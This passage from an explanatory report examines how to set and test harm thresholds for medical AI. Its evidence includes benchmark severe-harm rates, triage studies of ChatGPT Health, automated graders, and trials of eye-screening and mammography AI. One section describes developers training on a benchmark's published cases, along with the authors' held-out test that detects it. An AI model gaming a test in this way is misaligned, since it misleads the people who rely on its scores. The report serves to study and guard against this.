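| Warn the patient that a worse reaction is possible | 8, 8, 8 | Yes | No error |

A case counts once towards the severe-harm rate if the answer contains one or more severe errors. This is sensible here because giving the dose and failing to withhold it are the same mistake.

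The researchers average the results over the eleven versions of each case, then over the 100 cases. A system that fails on one version usually fails on others too. Given the clustering that Wu and colleagues report, the 1,100 tasks provide roughly as much information as 120 to 180 unrelated cases.

They also calculate an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the system's listed recommendations that were appropriate) and recall (the share of the appropriate actions that it recommended):

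F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Both shares weight actions by the harm at stake, with weights of 1 for mild, 8 for moderate and 24 for severe. Wu and colleagues chose these weights because they kept the ranking of systems stable, not because a severe injury is 24 times as bad as a mild one. A system with 95% precision and 70% recall and one with 70% precision and 95% recall both score 81%, although the first errs mostly by leaving out actions it should recommend and the second by recommending actions it shouldn't.

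### Harm rates in the 2026 version

The main comparison covers 20 general language models and four clinical tools that search medical documents before they answer (retrieval-augmented generation). The advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The clinical tools had the lowest rates, with no statistically significant differences among them. Klaus and MacCarthy (2026) report in *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* that the general models ranged from 8.9% for GPT-5.5 to 24.5% for Llama 4 Maverick, a 2025 model from Meta. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors across all systems.

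For comparison, the researchers scored an imaginary adviser who takes no action except to reassure the patient. This approach had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any of the systems.

The 37% also helps in interpreting the other rates. Doing nothing fails in the cases where the raters agreed that some action was vital, and a severe omission is possible only in those cases. If all of GPT-5.5's severe errors were omissions, it left out something vital in about 24% of those cases (8.9 divided by 37). The equivalent figure for the best clinical tool is about 8%. As in the chest-pain example, the published rates are lower mainly because they also include patients who were in less danger.

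The advantage of clinical tools may not hold on other tests. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* describes a study in Nature Medicine in which general models outscored clinical tools. On realistic health scenarios, GPT scored 88.0%, compared with 62.6% for OpenEvidence, a search engine for doctors, and 61.3% for the AI version of UpToDate, a clinical reference work. That study used models from late 2025 and different grading criteria. A hospital choosing between the two kinds of system would need to test both on its own doctors' questions.

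### Doctors with and without AI

Wu and colleagues also gave the cases to 101 US physicians in general fields such as family medicine. Each wrote plans for six cases: two using ordinary references without AI, two with a chat window running GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked, including commercial AI tools. The grader scored their plans by F1, as it did for the AI systems.

The doctors did modestly better in both conditions that allowed AI. Some never used it, and those who did exchanged an average of 1.8 messages per case and often left good suggestions out of their plans. AI-assisted doctors still scored below the leading models working alone. If they had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their own, the combined plans would have scored higher than either set alone.

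The study is good evidence that AI can improve a generalist's written plan. It is weaker evidence about how dangerous the doctors' own plans were, because a doctor may not write down a routine step they would take anyway, and the grader would count that as an omission. The main outcome was the F1 score, but a non-inferiority test for safety would need the rate of severe errors in each group.

The right comparator for the AI system depends on how quickly a clinic can get specialist advice. In these cases, a generalist was unsure and asked a specialist. Where the specialist replies within a day or two, the system should be compared with that reply. Comparing it with a generalist working alone is fair only where specialist advice is slow or unavailable.

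### Older figures and current rankings

ICT&Health's *12 most accurate AI models for medical questions* (2026) reports that the December 2025 version found the potential for severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases, with omissions making up 76.6% of errors. The revision added the variants and changed the models, prompts and scoring, so its higher maximum of 24.6% doesn't mean that models have become more dangerous. The earlier version also had a much smaller human comparison, with ten physicians and 30 of the cases. Lazarus's *A new medical AI study found the same flaw in OpenEvidence, OpenAI* (2026), a July article about the newer tests, still used the earlier version's figure of 76.6% for omissions.

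ARISE, the research network behind NOHARM, runs a public leaderboard. Developers give ARISE access to their systems and software runs the tests, according to ARISE's *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard*. Companies advertise the results. AMBOSS, a German medical reference company, says it ranks first. Mullie (2026) says in *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study* that his company's tool beat OpenEvidence, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. The chart in Doximity's press release covers only leading US models, so both companies may be right.

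OpenEvidence's chief executive, Daniel Nadler, complained to Lazarus that a rigorous study would not allow re-tests. Wu and colleagues report that one company asked to be re-tested because it had been updating its system, and publish both results. This dispute matters little for safety because the clinical tools' severe-harm rates did not differ significantly.

In late November 2026, Medscape announced a score of 88.6% on the revised benchmark and listed its rivals' best published scores as 86.2%, 84.5% and 80.0%. These scores measure the overall quality of the recommendations, so 88.6% does not mean that 11.4% of answers are dangerous.

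### Why these are not injury rates

On the benchmark's questions, which doctors had found hard enough to send to a specialist, about 9% of the best general model's answers contained advice or an omission that three physicians considered severely harmful. This result is narrower than Klaus and MacCarthy's claim that the model gives health-related responses with the potential for severe harm almost one time in ten.

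Most medical questions are easier than the benchmark's. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of the questions a clinic puts to GPT-5.5 are as hard as the benchmark's and that the severe-harm rate on the rest is 0.5%. The overall rate would then be 0.9%, about a tenth of the published figure.

The rates also assume that the doctor does exactly what the answer recommends and nothing else. A doctor might order a missing blood test without being told, or may have ordered it already. The physician study shows that doctors also ignore good advice, so the rates could be too high or too low. Each system gets only one turn, too. It can't ask about a missing detail or look at the patient's chart, and the doctor can't reply that the plan seems risky.

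Other features of the benchmark make the rates too low. Because all three raters must agree, some severe errors count as moderate, and dangerous advice that is not on the list is not counted. The reviewers' clarifications may also have made the cases easier than the original messages. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this last problem, and also that the ratings reflect practice at academic medical centres. Nobody can correct for all of these effects at once, so a benchmark rate cannot simply be converted into a number of injured patients.

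### Prompts, wording and reminders

A model's harm rate depends on how it is tested. Wu and colleagues tested systems without special instructions, and again with a prompt asking for complete recommendations in about 200 or 500 words. The prompt improved the general models' results and worsened those of the clinical tools, though the clinical tools still did better as a group. All the models did worse on the variants, even though the right advice had not changed. Scores were also lower when researchers typed the questions into the products by hand than when software sent them directly, but the two rounds took place on different dates.

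A prompt that sounds safer can make a model's advice more harmful. In the December 2025 version, models were tested with one prompt to avoid harm at all costs and give no more than five recommendations unless necessary, and another to maximise benefit and minimise harm. GPT-5, which tended to recommend little, became safer when encouraged to recommend more, because it left out fewer necessary steps. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which already recommended a lot, became less safe when encouraged to recommend more.

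Researchers led by Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, measured the effect of brief safety reminders on AI models in a study published in *Communications Medicine* in September 2026. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes how 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, received instructions that conflicted with a patient's safety and had to choose between safe and potentially harmful actions. The reminders encouraged the models to check the request or refer it to someone else. With the reminders, harmful choices fell from 16.6% to 10.1% overall, and 19 of the 20 models improved.

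If the limit had been 15%, the models would on average have failed without the reminder and passed with it. A threshold therefore has to apply to a complete product, including its hidden instructions, and the developer should repeat the test whenever those instructions change. Medical Economics (2025) reports that six models in an earlier Mount Sinai study repeated or elaborated on invented medical details in up to 83% of simulated cases, and that cautionary prompts also reduced the errors there but did not eliminate them.

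The reminder study produced more than 10 million outputs from only 601 cases, of which 501 were variations on 50 templates and 100 came from a database of hospital records. Such heavy repetition gives a precise rate for those cases but little information about others. It also shows how consistent the models are. The researchers ran tasks in groups of ten identical runs, and in 80.4% of the groups all ten answers fell into the same category. Some of the remaining groups contained both safe and harmful choices, so a system that answers a dangerous question correctly once may get it wrong the next time.

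### Automated graders

Physicians can't read every answer each time a developer updates a model, so benchmarks increasingly use other models as graders. NOHARM's grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. But its task is fairly simple, because physicians have already decided which actions are harmful and the grader only has to recognise them in an answer.

*No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026) put 3,000 medical questions from three existing tests to one small model, Ministral-14B. Excluding empty responses left 2,849 answers. Five models scored each answer from 0 to 1 on seven kinds of harm, including false information, psychological harm and loss of privacy. An answer counted as critical if the median of the five scores reached 0.4 for any kind of harm. On one test 13.4% of answers were critical, on another 9.0%, and on the third 2.9%.

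The five graders scored very differently. One grader's scores for social harm were about twice the panel's average, while another's scores for false information were only 40% of the average. The paper cites earlier research in which the agreement between AI graders on absolute scores was 0.042, barely better than chance.

Using the median score prevents one unusual grader from deciding the result, but it can also overrule a minority that is correct. If the scores are 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the median is 0.3 and the answer passes, even though two graders scored it as seriously harmful. Ministral-14B was also one of the five graders, so its scores counted towards the grades for its own answers. Without physicians' ratings of the same answers, the 13.4% is better treated as the share of answers a doctor should check than as a harm rate.

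Human graders also disagree about severity, as the eye-care study showed. Even an accurate grader can overestimate the rate of harm when harm is rare. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 answers are severely harmful, and that a grader catches 45 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The grader flags about 145 answers, or 1.45%, almost three times the true rate of 0.5%. Physicians could check the flagged answers and remove the false alarms, but they would have to read a sample of the others to estimate how many harmful ones the grader missed.

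### Setting a threshold on a benchmark

If a health service required a severe-harm rate below 5% on NOHARM, GPT-5.5 would fail at 8.9%. The best clinical tool's rate of 2.9% is below the limit, but with the equivalent of 120 to 180 unrelated cases, its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1% to 7%. A cautious service should require the upper confidence limit to be below 5%, and that tool would then fail too. 100 cases are far too few to test a limit of 0.05%, like the one in the earlier example.

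The "do nothing" reference is no use as a pass mark either, because even the worst system beat it. The plans of doctors working without AI would make a better one, since the doctors had the same cases and the same grader. A health service could reject any system that makes more severe errors than those doctors, or that makes any of a short list of known dangerous mistakes, such as repeating a drug after a life-threatening reaction. Developers could rerun the benchmark after every update to check that the new version is no worse than the old one.

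A limit on omissions would need a second limit on unnecessary recommendations. The cardiologist Eric Topol, who co-chairs Doximity's physician-review programme, told Lazarus that omissions should be "as close to zero as possible". A system could achieve that by recommending every conceivable test. NOHARM's precision measure captures some of this excess, but its raters considered only medical harm to the patient, not the cost of a needless scan or the longer queue for other people.

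Any pass mark would also give developers a reason to train on the test. Wu and colleagues published 30% of the cases and kept the rest private. To see what cheating would look like, they gave two models the published cases and the correct recommendations. Both scored almost perfectly on those cases but not on the private ones. None of the systems in the comparison showed this pattern. Someone would still have to add new cases over time, because developers learn a little from each round of private testing about what the graders reward.

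*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a 2026 comment in Nature Medicine, cautions in its supplement that strong results in studies based mostly on simulated cases do not establish safety in real care. NOHARM's cases come from real patients, but nobody acted on the AI systems' answers. A good score could therefore justify a first step in which a clinician approves every recommendation, but not removing that clinician, because the benchmark doesn't measure how many dangerous answers would then reach patients.

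## Tests of chatbots that advise patients

NOHARM tests advice to doctors. To test advice to patients, researchers have asked physicians to grade chatbots' answers to common questions, asked chatbots to sort written cases by urgency, and asked members of the public to use a chatbot to decide what to do. Only the last of these tests shows how people interpret the answers.

### Answers to common questions

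Draelos and colleagues tested chatbots with questions that people commonly type into a search engine, such as how to get rid of a headache or treat a baby's high fever. They entered the questions into the chatbots' public websites with no added instructions, and physicians judged the answers without knowing which chatbot had written each one. The physicians rated 5.0% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers unsafe, compared with 13.1% for Meta's Llama 3 models and 13.5% for GPT-4o. The share of answers rated "problematic", a broader category that also covers outdated claims, missing facts and confusing writing, ranged from 21.6% to 43.2%.

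The most common problem in the study was answering without first asking for important details. When asked about a child who had swallowed a penny, GPT-4o recommended watching the child and calling a paediatrician, but it didn't check that the object was a penny and not a button battery, which would need emergency removal.

These models are now two years old. The researchers chose only questions that ask for advice, because wrong answers to those are the most dangerous, so the unsafe rate across all health questions was probably lower. The study had no comparison group. The researchers expect doctors who know the patient to give unsafe answers far less than 5% of the time, but they didn't measure this.

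OpenAI has since compared its models with physicians in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). The physicians wrote replies to typical health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. Other physicians rated the replies from GPT-5.5 Instant, the model that free users get, higher than the physicians' replies and found that it missed fewer warning signs. But OpenAI didn't publish the share of dangerous replies from the model or the physicians, so nobody can use the comparison to check a non-inferiority margin.

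### ChatGPT Health and the missed emergencies

ChatGPT Health is a feature that lets people connect their medical records and health apps to ChatGPT. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York began testing it two days after its launch in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) describes 30 scenarios, each written once with symptoms and history only and once with added findings such as blood tests. The researchers tried every version in 16 variants, changing details such as the patient's race or whether family or friends had played down the symptoms, and collected 960 responses. Each time, the chatbot had to recommend monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department now.

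The chatbot under-triaged 33 of 64 emergencies (51.6%), each time advising the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It also recommended too much care in 83 of 128 responses (64.8%) about problems that patients could have monitored at home. Most of these 83 responses would have led to an unnecessary appointment, but none would have led to an emergency department visit.

The 51.6% under-triage rate comes from two conditions. An asthma attack that persisted after four uses of an inhaler accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The other five involved diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The researchers also tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, and the supplement to the paper shows that the chatbot missed none in 128 responses. The under-triage rate is 17% across all six conditions and 88% for asthma alone. A limit on missed emergencies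 therefore needs to specify which conditions the test includes and how much weight each one gets.

A safeguard for suicidal users also worked inconsistently. A banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses when a 27-year-old wrote that he had thought about taking a lot of pills, but in none when the message also included normal blood results.

OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, according to Pulse Today, a British news site for health professionals. A spokesperson added that the company was still working on safety and reliability before a broader rollout, according to Medical Economics.

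### The same cases in a different format

The Mount Sinai prompt required the chatbot to give its recommendation as a single letter, even if it would normally ask a question first. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) ran the 60 basic cases, without the variants, on six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They changed the wording, the answer format or both. The following rates cover the asthma and ketoacidosis emergencies.

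| Wording of the case | Answer format | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Letter | 20.8% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50.0% |

With the rewritten wording, the graders put every under-triaged free-text answer in the category for care within 24 to 48 hours, but the advice was often more urgent. For ketoacidosis without blood results, the models told the patient to check their glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. The graders, also language models, had to reduce this plan to one letter. Across all 60 cases, 60% of the free-text answers to the rewritten versions depended in this way on something the patient still had to check or report.

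OpenAI's objection therefore has some merit, since the answer format alone can more than double the measured rate. But the retest doesn't show that the advice is safe. Someone who reads "be seen today" at eleven at night may wait until morning, and in every format most responses under-triaged the asthma case without test results. The researchers also tested general models, not ChatGPT Health. They recommend scripting the patient's replies so that a chatbot can ask questions before its advice is graded. A health service that sets a limit would also have to decide beforehand whether conditional advice counts as a missed emergency.

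One possible safeguard is to send a case to a nurse whenever the chatbot gives its own answer a low confidence rating. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) suggests that this would do little good. The chatbots in that test missed 23 psychiatric emergencies and gave a high confidence rating every time.

### When members of the public ask

For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked each to imagine facing one or two of ten medical scenarios at home. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Three groups consulted a chatbot running GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all models from 2024. A control group used whatever they normally would,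 mostly web searches or their own knowledge.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using those models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People in the control group chose the right action about as often as the chatbot users did and were more likely to name a relevant condition.

Some of the loss occurred because users didn't give the chatbots the necessary information. In the actual conversations, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition only 66% to 73% of the time. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out necessary information, and only seven of those 16 users mentioned further symptoms later. The rest of the loss came after the chatbots replied. They suggested about two conditions per conversation, of which only a third were correct, and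 the conditions users chose were hardly more likely to be correct.

Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Two people wrote very similar messages about a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

A chatbot can meet a limit on harmful outputs while many of its users make dangerous choices. Suppose someone with a sudden, violent headache writes only that their head hurts and asks whether it could be stress. A physician who grades the reply without knowing about the sudden onset might accept advice to rest. Or the chatbot might correctly list a haemorrhage among several possible causes, and the user might decide it is a migraine. A test of outputs might count neither reply as harmful, even though both users would stay at home. A health service could also limit the share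 of test users who choose less urgent care than they need.

Tests without human participants did not predict these failures. For some scenarios, models scored above 80% on related exam questions, while people using the models scored below 20% on the scenarios themselves. When language models played the patients, the results were better than with real people and only weakly related to theirs.

The participants weren't ill, and people may describe their own symptoms more fully than scripted ones. Newer chatbots may also ask better questions. Developers would have to repeat the experiment with current models to learn how much of the gap remains.

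### How ChatGPT Health reached more people

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026 for a small group of early users, with a waiting list for others. People in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK were not eligible. In *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), OpenAI promised wider access "in the coming weeks", as it made improvements. The expansion took about six months. eWeek's *OpenAI Makes ChatGPT Health Available to US Adults on Web and iOS* (2026) reported on 27 July that all eligible US adults could use it.

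OpenAI did not set a maximum rate of harmful advice for wider access in its January announcement or its June results, and none appears in news coverage of the July release. In January it cited its results on HealthBench, its own collection of health conversations scored against criteria written by physicians. Draelos and colleagues object that HealthBench penalises unsafe advice only if a physician listed that particular mistake beforehand. In June, OpenAI said the share of health responses with a possible factual error had fallen by 71% in two months. It gave no starting rate, so the share could have fallen from 10% to 2.9% or from 0.1% to 0.03%.

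The most useful figures came with the July release. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*, Ashley Alexander, OpenAI's vice-president of health products, said that its latest GPT-5 models correctly recommended immediate emergency care more than 99% of the time and avoided unnecessary emergency referrals 99% of the time. She was right to give both rates, but they were results, not limits that OpenAI had committed to in advance. The article also doesn't say which emergencies the tests included. This matters because ChatGPT Health caught every textbook emergency in the Mount Sinai tests but missed half of the others.

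The limited first step also protected fewer people than it might seem, because OpenAI had restricted access to the new feature but not to medical advice from ChatGPT. More than 70% of the early users kept discussing their health in the main chat, and over 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT health questions in January. Fierce Healthcare also reports a lawsuit by a Florida man who says that ChatGPT's advice in 2025 delayed his treatment for a blood clot in the lung. He has asked a court to halt ChatGPT Health until independent evaluators find it safe.

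### A rival that published its limits

Verily, a health technology company, set numeric limits before testing its chatbot, the Personal Health Assistant. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* (Patwardhan, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which used a fixed version of the chatbot and 772 invented cases. A language model played the patient, and up to five physicians judged how urgent each case was. The chatbot could pass only if the upper confidence bound of each error rate was below the company's limit.

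| Error | Limit | Result | Upper confidence limit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent case sent to less urgent care | 5% | 6.9% (28 of 406) | 9.8% | Failed |
| Non-urgent case told to manage at home | 15% | 18.4% (56 of 305) | 23.2% | Failed |
| Less urgent case sent to more urgent care than needed | 30% | 11.0% (40 of 364) | 14.7% | Passed |

Verily published the failures and concluded that the product needed refinement and a study with real users before broader clinical use. This is close to a working threshold, though it covers one early step and not a series of releases. The numbers are less well justified, because the researchers found no accepted limit for remote advice to adults. They relied instead on the trauma triage targets, other published error rates and the view that zero misses is unrealistic without a physical examination. They did not calculate how many injuries a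 5% miss rate would cause.

The result also depended on how clear the cases were. The assistant missed 3 of the 312 cases that all the physicians agreed were urgent, and 25 of the 94 on which they did not all agree. A developer could therefore meet the same limit by testing only clear cases. The patients were also simulated, and the Oxford results suggest that real users would do worse.

### One million conversations

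Needless referrals waste patients' time and money, expose them to unnecessary tests, and make seriously ill people wait longer. Users may also start ignoring warnings if a chatbot gives one for every headache. A health service therefore needs limits on both missed emergencies and needless referrals.

Suppose people have one million conversations with a chatbot about new symptoms, 20,000 of which concern an emergency. A health service will accept at most 500 missed emergencies (2.5%) and 20,000 needless emergency referrals (about 2% of the other conversations). The first chatbot in the table has the rates OpenAI gave in July, and the others are invented.

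| Chatbot | Emergencies missed | Needless emergency referrals | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 99% of the time in both groups | 200 | 9,800 | Meets both limits |
| Misses 0.1% of emergencies, sends 10% of the others | 20 | 98,000 | Too many referrals |
| Sends everyone | 0 | 980,000 | Too many referrals |

If the only limit were on missed emergencies, all three chatbots would pass, and the one that refers everyone would look best. The second chatbot catches 180 more emergencies than the first but makes 88,200 more needless referrals, or 490 for each extra emergency. The health service would have to decide whether that is worthwhile.

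These counts assume that people give the chatbot all the facts and follow its advice. If one in ten people with an emergency instead left out a decisive symptom, and the first chatbot recognised only half of those emergencies, it would fail to send 1,180 people to hospital, not 200. If one in ten of those it did send stayed at home anyway, another 1,882 people would go without emergency care. The total would be 3,062, about 15 times the number from the test of outputs.

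Real users often disregard such advice. In one study covered by *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, 53% of patients whom a tool had classed as emergencies did not go to an emergency department within 48 hours. In another, only 60% of people who received over-cautious advice intended to follow it, which reduces the burden of needless referrals but suggests that people ignore some correct warnings too.

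The 3,062 people are not necessarily worse off because of the chatbot. It has helped if 4,000 of the 20,000 would have stayed at home without it, but it has done harm if only 2,000 would have, even though it met both limits. A health service can find out which is the case only by including a group without the chatbot, as Bean and colleagues did.

### Safe on average, dangerous in places

Recent models do very well on some tests of patient questions, but their errors can be concentrated in a few topics. A study in the Journal of Medical Internet Research tested four models on parents' questions about children's eyesight and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Yesil (2026), in *Top AI Models Pass Clinical Checks but Retain Blindspots*, reports that the models recommended the correct course in 477 of 480 responses. Eight responses (1.7%) were unsafe, all in two groups of related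 prompts. In a harder round, 13 of 360 responses (3.6%) were unsafe, all from two scenarios.

Yesil recommends firm safeguards for high-risk situations, such as a parent changing a child's ADHD medication. As in the earlier kidney-failure example, a developer could have the chatbot refer all such questions to a clinician. Testers can find clusters of failures by asking each dangerous question in many ways and reporting the failures for each question separately.

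Persistent users can also push a chatbot into mistakes. *When conviction outpaces evidence* describes simulated conversations in which three models gave 1,440 responses to adults who suspected they had ADHD. The models went beyond what could safely be concluded in 22.2% of responses when users grew more certain of their diagnosis without offering new evidence, compared with 9.6% when users supplied more clinical detail. A test that stops after the first answer would miss this effect.

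## Clinical trials that fixed a limit in advance

Verily set its limits before a test with simulated patients. Researchers can do the same in trials with real patients, and writing the limit down first stops them from choosing a lenient one once they know the result. The developers of an eye-screening system and the researchers in a Swedish breast-screening trial both set limits in advance. Researchers in Kenya and Boston planned how to watch for harm and when to step in, but set no maximum rate of harm.

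### IDx-DR and diabetic eye disease

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes causes to the blood vessels of the retina, at the back of the eye. It can cause blindness, but treatment works best when doctors find it early. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that looks for the disease in photographs of the retina. It was the first medical AI system that the agency allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician also interpreting the images. According to the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018), staff in a primary care office take the photographs, and the software recommends either referral to an eye specialist or another screening in 12 months. If the software misses the disease, the likely harm to the patient is a year's delay.

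Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) describe the trial behind this decision in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten US primary care practices. Certified photographers took a wider set of images of the same eyes, and expert readers in Wisconsin used these images to decide who had more than mild disease. IDx, the developer, paid for the trial, but an outside company kept the software locked so that IDx could not adjust it or see the results early.

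IDx and the FDA had discussed targets of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. The formal statistical test used lower limits, requiring results that ruled out a true sensitivity below 75% and a true specificity below 77.5%.

| | Target | Floor in the formal test | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 75% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 77.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

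Both results beat their targets. But the interval for sensitivity starts at 81.8%, so the trial showed that the true sensitivity is above 75% but did not show that it is above 85%. Anyone who takes 85% as the guaranteed minimum will expect more protection than the trial established. If 200 of 1,000 patients have the disease, a system with 85% sensitivity misses 30 of them, and one with 75% sensitivity misses 50.

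Abràmoff and colleagues say only that the targets reflected regulatory requirements and the number of people they expected to enrol. They do not estimate how much sight patients would lose at different levels of sensitivity. They do explain that a missed case endangers the patient, while a false alarm leads to an examination by a specialist, who can rule out the disease before anyone treats it. This difference is a good reason to require higher sensitivity than specificity, as the targets do, but the floors in the formal test require higher specificity than sensitivity.

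The software missed 25 of the 198 people with more than mild disease. It did better on dangerous cases, catching 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed a threat to their sight. When the experts also used a scan that measures swelling in the retina, they identified 51 such people, of whom the software caught 47. A year's delay would hurt these patients most, but the trial set no separate limit for them.

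Missing data could also have changed the result. Forty people had no complete expert grading, and if the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, below the target but still clearly above the floor. The software could not read the images of another 33 people, ten of whom had the disease. Referring everyone with unreadable images would allow those ten cases to be caught, but sending them home would lower the software's effective sensitivity to 83%. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, a later study, also found lower accuracy once it included patients with unreadable or missing images.

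### How eye doctors would have fared

Abràmoff and colleagues cite three earlier studies that compared ophthalmologists' eye examinations with the same grading standard. The doctors' average sensitivity was 33%, 34% and 73%, below even the 75% floor in all three studies. The comparison is rough because the doctors examined different patients from those in the trial, but it is still good evidence that an ordinary eye examination doesn't meet the 85% standard.

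Fewer than half of people with diabetes have that eye examination as often as recommended. If 200 of 1,000 patients have the disease, half of all patients see an ophthalmologist, and the ophthalmologist detects 73% of cases, the ophthalmologist will find 73 cases. Software that screened all 1,000 at their usual clinic would find 170 cases if its sensitivity were 85%, and 100 if it were only 50%.

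The benefit rule would therefore support a much lower minimum sensitivity for patients who skip their eye examinations. Patients who do attend would be worse off if a clinic replaced the examination with software whose sensitivity was below 73%. The replacement could also miss other diseases that an examination might find. Eleven people in the trial had an enlarged optic disc cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the software, which checks only for retinopathy, referred five of them.

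### What later eye-screening systems had to show

The 2018 decision created a new device category, retinal diagnostic software, according to an FDA document reproduced by the consultancy Innolitics. Later products in the category did not all have to meet the same thresholds. According to a record copied by Innolitics (2022), AEYE-DS had to exceed 82% sensitivity and 87% specificity. It reached 93.0% and 91.4% in a study of 531 people. Innolitics (2020) lists a trial of EyeArt with 655 participants and sensitivities of 92.9% to 100% across the groups tested.

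Sternini and colleagues proposed a stricter rule, which would have required AEYE-DS to beat the systems already on sale. The sensitivity required of AEYE-DS was lower than IDx-DR had achieved, so the FDA was not applying that rule. AEYE-DS did better in its study than IDx-DR had, but its sensitivity matched the bottom of EyeArt's range, so it might not have met the stricter rule.

The 2022 update to IDx-DR faced an easier test than the original. Its developer had to show that version 2.3 was substantially equivalent to an earlier version, and it reused the data from the original trial, according to Innolitics (2022). Version 2.3 had a sensitivity of 87.7% and a specificity of 90.1%. Testing two versions on the same patients is a precise way to check whether an update has made the software worse. It is weaker evidence of how the software will perform on new patients, because developers who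 know the old results can tune the software to them.

### Cancers found between screenings

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. Researchers tested whether AI could make some second readings unnecessary. The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, and two radiologists read only those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. One radiologist read the rest. The software also helped the radiologists look for cancers. Their reading workload fell by 44%, but women whose mammograms scored below 10 no longer had a second reader who might have spotted a tumour the first one missed.

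The researchers could not judge this risk from the number of cancers found at screening, because AI might find more slow-growing tumours that would never have caused harm while missing a dangerous one. They therefore counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* explains that these cancers tend to be more aggressive and more often fatal than those found at screening. Screening can't prevent all of them, since some tumours grow quickly after a mammogram that was truly clear.

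*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by standard reading. The non-inferiority margin was 20%, so the upper confidence limit for the ratio of the AI group's interval cancer rate to the standard group's had to be below 1.2. The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women and the standard group had 1.76. The ratio was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so AI-supported reading met the trial's non-inferiority criterion.

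The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that the AI group included 53,043 women, so the rates can be converted into numbers of cancers.

| | Interval cancers per 1,000 women | In a group of 53,043 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reading | 1.76 | 93 |
| AI-supported reading | 1.55 | 82 |
| Upper confidence limit for AI | 2.08 | 110 |
| Highest rate the margin allows | 2.11 | 112 |

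The margin would have allowed a true increase of about 19 interval cancers in this group, or 350 per million women screened. The trial's abstract gives no reason for choosing 20%. Practical limits may have played a part, because interval cancers are so rare that fewer than 200 occurred among 100,000 women, and a 5% margin would have needed a far larger trial.

The test was harder to pass than "up to 20% worse" suggests. By a rough calculation, 84 interval cancers in the AI group instead of 82 would have pushed the upper confidence limit above 1.2, and the trial would have failed. The AI group needed about a tenth fewer interval cancers than the other group to rule out a true rate a fifth higher. The trial doesn't prove that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes both a reduction and an increase.

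Other results make a serious hidden loss less likely. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that most of the additional cancers were small and invasive but had not spread to the lymph nodes. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 versus 89).

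Interval cancers take up to two years to appear, so the researchers also needed an earlier warning. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, which looked for a fall in the number of cancers found at screening and found none. Screening detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, and 1.5% of women in each group had a false alarm. An early check like this can catch a gross failure, but interval cancers still determine whether the system passes.

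### AI Consult in Nairobi

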